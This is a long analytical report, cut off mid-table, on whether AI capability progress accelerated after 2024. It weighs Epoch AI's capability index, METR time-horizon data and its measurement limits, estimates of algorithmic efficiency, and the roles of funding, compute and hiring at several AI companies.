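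Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said in a speech at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. By early December, the two countries had a way to discuss AI accidents but had not agreed to slow AI development.

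### Whether concern about speed is evidence of speed

People who take these warnings as evidence of acceleration can point out that AI executives see unreleased models and private research data. These executives also have commercial reasons to want fast progress. A slowdown could reduce OpenAI's sales, so Altman's support for one is more informative than his praise for an OpenAI product would be.

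The opposing view is that people react to what AI systems can already do, whether or not progress is speeding up. OpenAI paused because a model had gained access to the internet. Steady progress could also have produced such a model, only later. Executives may also have other motives, since safety rules can cost a small competitor more than they cost a rich company, and warning people that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities.

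Some policies that slow AI development have little to do with how fast AI is improving. Texans objected to data centres because of water shortages, pollution and the strain on the grid, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. They could have the same objections if AI models had stopped improving but more people were using them.

The record of congressional hearings also suggests that government attention is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. The number of witnesses jumped after ChatGPT's release, so legislators were responding to a product, and some of the progress behind it was years old.

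The calls for a slowdown are therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Suppose someone thinks accelerating and steady progress are equally likely. They see an 80% chance that executives would call for a slowdown if progress is accelerating, and a 60% chance if it is steady but already fast. Hearing the calls should raise their estimated chance of acceleration from 50% to only about 57%.

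## Benchmark records of how fast capabilities improve

Benchmark scores are the most direct public evidence about acceleration, because they measure the models themselves. In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed test of this evidence, which checked whether progress on each of four measures of capability had been faster than linear since 2023.

| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of acceleration |
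|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, combined | Strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software and machine learning tasks | Strong |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks, from school competitions to research problems | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They run from a constant pace of progress to a pace that rises without limit.

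| Curve | What it would mean for the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Changes once, possibly with a sudden jump |
| Line with at most one break | Changes once, if the data justify a break |
| Line with a logarithmic bend | Keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Keeps rising, at a speed set by the data |
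| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises so fast that capability becomes infinite on a fixed date |

A more flexible curve will almost always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of models from the next six months. It recorded the errors, added one more model to the first group and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI also removed models from the data to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

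On the three measures that showed acceleration, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that keep bending upward also predicted well, so the study established that progress had sped up, but not whether it was still speeding up. The two-line fit also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to group reasoning models separately.

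There are two possible explanations for why WeirdML shows no clear acceleration. Models may really have improved at a steady rate on it, because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. Or the series may have too little data to reveal a change, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models.

### One break or a continuing acceleration

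In an earlier analysis, using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set an ECI record since December 2021. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024. The record score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it.

These estimates are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, its 90% interval ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the increase in pace and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how strongly the test penalised the extra line. In METR's time horizon data, the pace increased by a smaller amount, 40%, and the break came in October 2024.

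The April date is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This may be partly because the method fits connected lines, which cannot show a sudden jump and so start to rise before it happens. But non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. By Epoch AI's later scores, they gained 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 8.8 points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

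In a follow-up analysis with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Other models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was almost 5 points above that of the other models, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

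The next table, calculated from the same scores, follows the record holder regardless of type.

| Period | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o to o1-mini (September 2024) | 7.8 | 23.5 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The index rose quickly in mid-2024 and then kept rising at a steady rate, much higher than before. The rates in the last two periods are almost identical, as expected from a single break in the trend. If progress had kept accelerating, the last period should have been clearly faster than the previous one.

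Comparisons like this depend on where each period starts and ends. GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 but scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, which put it about two points below the trend. If GPT-5 Pro divided the last two periods instead of GPT-5, the pace would seem to rise from 12.8 to 18.2 points a year. Almost all of that apparent acceleration comes from choosing an unusually low dividing point, so a fitted line is more reliable than a comparison of two models.

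If the index continues to rise by 14 points a year, as it would after a single break, it will gain 42 points in three years. If progress keeps accelerating, with the yearly gain starting at 14 points and growing by half each year, the index will gain 66.5 points. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would then be about 30 times as long on the second path as on the first.

Some people expect the time horizon to start doubling faster even if research does not speed up. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, many think that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage tasks that take several months, so each doubling would need less new skill than the last. A reader of the article objected that this does not happen with people, since a junior programmer who can complete a task of several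 weeks cannot automatically plan and guide a major project.

### METR's time horizon in different periods

Published doubling times for METR's trend differ, partly because they depend on the starting date. In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) used six or seven months. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's chart before its November update. The figures below are calculated from an early version of METR's results, as republished by Epoch AI, and use only the first and last model in each period.

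| Period | Change in the time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 5 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-4 to o1-preview (September 2024) | 5 minutes to 22 minutes | about 9 months |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 22 minutes to 4.8 hours | about 4 months |

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison. Progress after September 2024 was more than twice as fast as in the 18 months before, but only about 45% faster than in the years leading up to GPT-4. The 45% figure is uncertain because METR's estimate for GPT-2 is very rough.

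The ECI shows a similar slow period. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scored 109 in Epoch AI's extended data, and GPT-4, released fifteen months later, scored 126. That is about 13 points a year, close to the pace since 2024, although GLaM's true score could be anywhere from 89 to 116. METR has also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Part of the acceleration since 2024 may therefore be a recovery from a slow period.

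The newest models have been harder to place on METR's scale. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the record holder from two months earlier. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the model was above the trend, although many people took the result as a sign of acceleration.

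The interval is so wide because METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if the model completes some tasks and fails others. The longest tasks in the set took people about 30 hours. If a model completes most of the long tasks, METR has too few failures to determine whether the model's time horizon is 20 hours or 100 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The gap between 8 and 20 hours is about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Estimates above about 16 hours on that set of tasks therefore show little more than that the model is very capable.

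METR's method also affects the results. When METR corrected it in March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. That difference equals about a month of progress, so it hardly changes a trend that covers several years, but it matters much more to anyone trying to detect acceleration from the last two or three models.

Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, followed about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the same question. Todd found that outside estimates put it close to the ECI trend but that it seemed ahead of trend on autonomous coding tasks. He thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. He expected the model to have a time horizon of about six hours at an 80% success rate and called this a key result to watch. Naam reads the eventual figure from METR's chart as four hours. In *AI R&D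 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks unreleased models contradict that reading.

In November 2026, METR extended the scale with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, compared with eightfold for a four-month doubling time.

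The difference is too small to show a new acceleration, especially since METR changed the tasks at the same time. METR also had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks, so the top of the scale is less certain than the part based on timed attempts. Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of the update.

### Whether the scale could create the break

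A one-point rise on the ECI or a doubling of the time horizon need not mean the same gain in ability at every level, so a break in either trend could come from the tests instead of the models.

If test-makers replace short tasks with long ones, the same improvement in a model's reliability can produce a much larger gain in scores. Suppose a model's chance of completing each step correctly rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on single-step tasks rises by five points, while its success rate on tasks that need ten correct steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%.

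METR's original task set was a mixture of this kind. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* counts 66 single-step tasks that took people up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that took a minute to 30 hours, and seven research tasks that took at least eight hours. The ECI would have a similar problem if many of its newer benchmarks were hard tests of reasoning. The two series could then share a measurement error, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than two independent results.

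The best reply for the ECI is that its formula already allows for tests on which scores rise steeply, provided that every benchmark follows the same basic S-curve. For the time horizon, the objection doesn't fit the timing. GPT-4 had moved well beyond the single-step tasks by March 2023, when its time horizon was about five minutes, but the trend did not speed up until the second half of 2024.

A stronger check would use the same set of tests for the whole period. WeirdML V2 comes closest and showed steady progress, but it has too little early data to be conclusive. Some of the break may therefore come from how capabilities were measured. The steady progress since 2024 is also uncertain, because the scale could be hiding a change in pace.

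### Tasks that a computer can mark

The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that developers have tried to improve these skills and that computers can easily check the answers, so progress on other skills may not have sped up.

Shifting training effort toward coding could produce a temporary acceleration. If a company moves half of its training effort from other skills to coding, its coding scores will improve faster and its other skills will probably improve more slowly. Once most of the effort has moved, the company can't repeat the gain. An index made up mainly of coding and mathematics tests would capture the faster progress but miss much of the slower progress in other skills.

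METR's November update included tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Witkin notes that no earlier model had completed more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

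These findings show that models are worse at such work, but models could still be improving at it just as quickly. To test for acceleration, METR would need results on the same judgment tasks over several years.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of that length without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Models are improving at real research work, but two measurements are not enough to tell whether the pace is rising.

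Naam estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The ECI would imply time horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam attributes part of the gap to METR's task times, which come from general programmers instead of experts in each field.

A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend. Researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Even so, the slower growth is a reason to doubt that the pace on benchmarks applies to research as a whole.

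In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus also objects to the 50% success rate, because a tool that fails half the time is of limited use. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its time horizon at 80% was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Over several years, however, the time horizon at 80% has also grown exponentially.

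### The people behind METR's task times

METR's scale depends on how long people took to do the tasks. For the 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, Witkin counts 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that such a small and unusual sample cannot represent programmers in general.

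He also objects that METR gave people a reason to work slowly by paying them $50 to $100 an hour. But METR also paid a bonus to anyone who completed the task, equal to half their hourly rate for the average time that people spent on it. The fastest person received another bonus, equal to their full rate for that average time. If the average is four hours and the rate is $100 an hour, someone who finishes first in three hours earns $900, while someone who succeeds in five hours earns $700. The bonuses therefore rewarded speed, at least for people who thought they could come first.

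Errors in the task times affect estimates of acceleration only if they distort long tasks by a larger or smaller factor than short ones. If every time were three times too long, each model's time horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. But people might take disproportionately more breaks or lose more time to unfamiliar tools on long tasks, which would inflate those times more.

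If METR's times are correct for tasks of about 20 minutes but twice as long as they should be for tasks of several hours, the corrected doubling time from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 would be 5.3 months instead of 3.9. Progress would still be much faster than between GPT-4 and o1-preview, but hardly faster than between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so most of the acceleration since GPT-2 would disappear.

Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen some of the tasks during training. He estimates that about a third of the task groups he could identify have public solutions, and that almost two thirds carry some risk of having appeared in training data. If later models memorised more of the answers than earlier ones, the measured trend would be too steep. He does not measure how memorisation changed over time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

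### More releases and saturated tests

Companies have been releasing models more often, which could make progress look faster. A company that used to release one large improvement a year may now release the same improvement in four steps. It could then set four benchmark records instead of one, even though its models improve by the same amount over the year.

Epoch AI addressed this by repeating its analysis on different versions of the data. One version included only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For another, Epoch AI drew a line between each record and the next and took a value from it for every day, so that months with many records counted no more than months with few. The main conclusions stayed the same.

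Extra releases also give companies more chances to set a record by luck. The 90% interval for a recent ECI score is about three points in each direction. If several models are equally capable, the highest score will exceed their true ability by about one point on average with two models and about 2.6 points with eight. Going from two models to eight would therefore add about 1.5 points to the record, compared with a total gain of almost 26 points between September 2024 and June 2026.

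Faster release schedules are harder to rule out. If companies cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three over a year, the public record for that year would contain 15 months of progress, so the pace would seem 25% faster. The effect would end when the delay stopped shrinking. Outsiders cannot detect it from a public benchmark series because they do not know when companies finished their models.

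Saturation usually makes progress look slower. Lee reports that the best score on MMLU, a test of subjects from law to computer science, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Meanwhile, the record on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

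The ECI avoids this by combining old and new benchmarks, but it needs a steady supply of harder tests. METR's time horizon becomes less precise as models complete its longest tasks. Adding longer ones is expensive, because METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and three would cost $24,000. Few experienced programmers could spare a month for such a task.

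METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person have to spend the same amount to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports results from $0 to $3,300 for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun. This kind of measure could keep working as models improve, but METR does not yet have enough results over time to test for acceleration.

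### What forecasts add

AI progress can beat forecasts without accelerating, because a beaten forecast only shows that the forecaster expected less progress. If someone predicts a gain of 8 ECI points every year and models gain 14 every year, progress will exceed the forecast every year even though its pace never changes.

The result also depends heavily on what is compared. According to Naam, AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months. METR's latest figure is far lower, at about a working week. But thezvi thinks the speed-up in AI research that METR reported at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

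## Comparisons of resources and results across years and companies

If money caused AI progress to accelerate, the money should have arrived before the acceleration, and the companies with the most resources should have improved fastest. Public data allow a rough check of both.

### The order of events

The table compares PitchBook-NVCA's figures for American venture capital with the highest ECI score in Epoch AI's data at the end of each year. For 2026, the funding figure covers the first half of the year, and the ECI score is the highest as of mid-August.

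| Year | AI's share of US venture capital | US venture capital for AI | Best ECI score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | $70.6bn | 126.2 | |
| 2024 | 54% | $115.8bn | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 65% | $209.0bn | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| 2026, part | 86% | $355.9bn | 162.5 | 7.4 |

Training compute also rose four- to fivefold a year, and world AI computing capacity, which capex helped to build, rose 3.3-fold. Anthropic's staff grew 2.7-fold from the end of 2024.

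The ECI began rising faster in about April 2024, after two years of falling venture funding for AI in the United States. The largest inflows came in 2025 and 2026, too late to have caused the change. The pace did not increase again when funding grew by 80% in 2025. The index gained more points in 2024 than in 2025, largely because the first reasoning models produced a one-off jump, and it has risen steadily since then.

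If installing chips takes three months and training and testing a model takes six, a company that raised money in January 2026 could release the model in October 2026 at the earliest, or in October 2028 if it first had to build a data centre. It is therefore too early to see the results of 2026's record funding. By the same reasoning, models released in April 2024 depended on money that companies committed between mid-2021 and mid-2023. That period includes part of the 2021 venture boom, but most AI startups that raised money then never trained a frontier model.

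The order of events can rule out a cause that came too late, but it can't identify the right one. The series has only one clear break, and many things changed in the years before it, including the size of training runs, the quality of training data and the number of people at the leading companies. The timing also fits the opposite explanation, in which better models attracted the money.

Funding may still have been necessary for the steady pace since 2024, because the ECI rises linearly only while compute or efficiency keeps multiplying. Investment may therefore have sustained this pace after something else changed the ECI's slope. Even that is uncertain, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

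### Splitting progress into compute and efficiency

Ho and colleagues separate the effect of compute from everything else with a simple equation:

*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, and *k* sets how much the score rises with extra compute. Better methods and better data both raise *b*. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way, so the differences in their scores should come from compute alone. With this estimate, Ho and colleagues could then work out *b* for other models and see how fast it rose.

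On the paper's scale, where one unit equals about 24 ECI points, *k* averages 0.168 and *b* rises by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The best scores rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods and data accounted for a little over half of the progress, and extra compute for the rest. But the three Llama generations gave quite different values of *k*. Depending on which value is right, the share from methods and data could be from under a fifth to about nine tenths.

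Under the central estimate, faster growth in compute is unlikely to have caused the acceleration. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year adds about 6 ECI points a year. For compute alone to explain the rise from 8 points a year to 15, its growth would have had to reach about 26-fold a year, far above the four- to fivefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, the contribution of everything else rose from about 2 points a year to 9. METR likewise ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

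### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ by a factor of 20. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is a threefold gain each year for models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training.

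| Estimate | Yearly gain | Uncertainty range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold | Pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold | Mostly pretraining, at the frontier |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold | All stages of training |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | | Catching up with earlier models |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60-fold | | Catching up with earlier models |

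MIRI's figures are higher partly because they measure how fast developers catch up. For each level of capability, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. Developers who are catching up know that their goal is achievable. They can also train a model on the output of a better one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger language model, BERT, while using 3% of the compute. A company at the frontier benefits less from distillation because it has no better model to copy.

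MIRI's results are also noisy, since each line passes through only a few models. The slopes in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold gain each year. One reader suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the average, because their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. Without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other objections remain, including that developers may have prepared newer models better for benchmarks and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer.

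Even the threefold estimate is uncertain. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of three- or fourfold a year, but one describes the compute needed for training and another comes from the falling prices of open models.

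### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to identify the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023 behind the threefold estimate.

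Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed modern components, such as a better way of encoding each word's position in a sentence, one at a time. Most components gave less than a twofold gain, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Improvements taken from other studies contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues could therefore account for a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

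Much of the rest came from two changes that help more in larger training runs. The more important was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, transformers needed about an eighth as much compute as LSTMs to reach a modest level of accuracy and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extending that trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

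Developers with small budgets gained much less. In a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in ten years. Under Moore's law, hardware would have improved 32-fold over the same period.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this can confuse measurements. The usual model is *C* = *A* · *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. They replace it with:

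*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

Suppose *A* is 20 and *T* is 10. The company has better algorithms than it can fully use, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100. If it doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 20 × 20 = 400. An analyst using the usual model would divide *C* by *T*, see the result rise from 10 to 20, and conclude that algorithms had become twice as good, even though *A* was still 20.

The choice of baseline can create a similar illusion. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model for each word. As training budgets rise, their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

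If efficiency depends on scale, some of the gains in *b* came from larger budgets, so money contributed more to progress than Ho and colleagues' equation implies. Efficiency gains would also have helped rich companies more than poor ones. However, Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so applying the results at 10^23 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test changes in training data, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that grow with scale in data on past models and reported that they were negligible. The experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, because developers of past models changed many things at once, but its size at the frontier remains very uncertain.

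Training data may have contributed more to AI progress than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested changes made to both between 2019 and 2025. The older data set held about 9 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer one drew on the whole internet, and its makers trained software to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han write that, on a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Millidge takes a similar view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) but sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more.

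Better data can also be expensive. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a training data supplier, has had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Investors may therefore have paid for some of the progress that needed no extra compute.

### Whether the faster pace was temporary

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the 2024 break roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. This suggests that AI progress sped up because developers found a new method that they could scale up very quickly from a small base. If so, the faster pace would end once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their compute.

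The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How well does RL scale* that reinforcement learning raised the training cost of the first reasoning models by only about 1%. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total by about 9%, and a hundred times as much would double it. A thousand times as much would make training 11 times as expensive as pretraining alone. The first increases would therefore have been cheap enough for a company to make without new investors.

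In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated how long rapid growth in reasoning training compute could last. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as in o1. If developers kept increasing this compute tenfold every few months, it would match the amount used in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

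If the strongest form of this explanation is right, progress should slow in 2026 and return to its old pace in 2027. The ECI would then rise by 6 to 8 points a year instead of 14, and METR's time horizon would double about every seven months instead of every four.

The 2026 data do not show such a slowdown. The best ECI score was 155.1 in December 2025, and at 8 points a year it would have reached about 159.0 by 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. No other model had beaten that score by mid-August, leaving the record two points below the trend. But the record was also that far below it in October 2025, before later models caught up. METR's November update, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, shows no slowdown either. Globaia reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled.

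The explanation could still be right about 2024 if the gains in 2026 had a different source. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It also says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so it can scale up both pretraining and the later training. Larger pretraining runs could therefore have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how companies divide their compute.

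Reinforcement learning also can't explain the whole break, because models without reasoning had begun to improve faster before o1 came out.

Ord argues that most of the gain came from letting models reason for longer, about 30 times as long in his example. If so, much of the cost has moved from training models to running them, and money for data centres may determine how many people can use a new ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

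### Companies that bought more compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher on the ECI, although Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This is strong evidence that a company can make a large advance without a larger training run.

GPT-4.5's disappointing reception is weaker evidence that compute had stopped helping than it seemed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the reception seemed to confirm doubts about scaling up pretraining. But GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is what Ho and colleagues' equation predicts for about eight times the compute. It probably looked weak because the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had already scored higher.

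The compute for GPT-5's training run also understates the compute used to develop the model. OpenAI had learned from o1 and o3, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. GPT-5's total excludes the compute for those earlier models, although GPT-5 may have needed them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built up its computing clusters very quickly. Its Grok-2 was almost 6 points below the ECI record in December 2024. By July 2025, Grok 4 was only 0.6 points below. A month later, however, GPT-5 scored 3.1 points more than Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute. By Ho and colleagues' equation, OpenAI was getting about 11 times as much from each unit of compute. xAI then fell back, and Grok 4.6 was 6.3 points below the record in August 2026.

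Extra compute probably helped xAI catch up, but it was not enough to take or keep the lead. A late starter can also use methods that others have published and hire people who already know how to train large models, so compute does not explain all of xAI's early gains.

Meta's case is a test of whether hiring, as well as spending, speeds up progress. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, then recruited well-known researchers from other companies and increased its spending. It released Muse Spark in April 2026. The table compares Meta's progress with that of other developers, using each one's best ECI score by the end of April.

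| Developer | April 2025 | April 2026 | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 133.0 | 152.6 | 19.5 |
| OpenAI | 147.1 | 161.7 | 14.7 |
| Anthropic | 141.8 | 155.9 | 14.1 |
| Mistral | 128.8 | 142.5 | 13.7 |
| xAI | 139.1 | 152.1 | 13.0 |
| Google | 144.6 | 154.6 | 10.0 |
| Alibaba | 139.6 | 149.4 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek | 139.7 | 149.2 | 9.5 |

Meta gained the most, as one would expect if the hiring and spending worked, but part of its gain may have come from switching to a reasoning model. Llama 4 Maverick was not a reasoning model, while most of Meta's main competitors already had one. When DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, its score rose by 6.6 points within a month. If Meta gained as much from the same step, its other improvements added about 13 points, close to the gains at OpenAI and Anthropic.

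Meta also had an unusually weak starting point. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B had been only one point below the record, so Muse Spark partly recovered lost ground. If the new staff and money had permanently sped up Meta's progress, the company should have kept gaining on the leaders. Four months after the original, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 2.6 points higher, a rate of about 8 points a year, and was 7.3 points below the record. Four months is too short to judge a research team, but so far Meta's progress looks more like a recovery than a lasting acceleration.

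The other rows show no simple link between resources and progress. Mistral, a much smaller French company, gained more than Google. But Mistral started further behind and could copy methods that Google had to find for itself.

### Developers with fewer chips

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after the full version of o1. R1 scored 3 points lower than o1 but 4 points higher than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. Epoch AI says R1 used less training compute than o1. It finds this less surprising if efficiency improves several-fold each year, because a developer that starts a few months later would then need much less compute to reach the same level. DeepSeek may also have used distillation.

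Later results from China are mixed. Between R1 and August 2026, DeepSeek's best score rose by about 10 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier trend, possibly because of a shortage of chips. But Moonshot, another Chinese developer, gained 11 points in the eight months between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, or about 16 points a year. Neither company publishes how much compute it uses for research, so their scores can't show how much export controls slowed them.

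Both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The next table lists some of the strongest open-weight models of their time. The last column shows how many months earlier a closed model had first scored at least as high on the ECI.

| Open-weight model | Release date | Points below the record | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1 |
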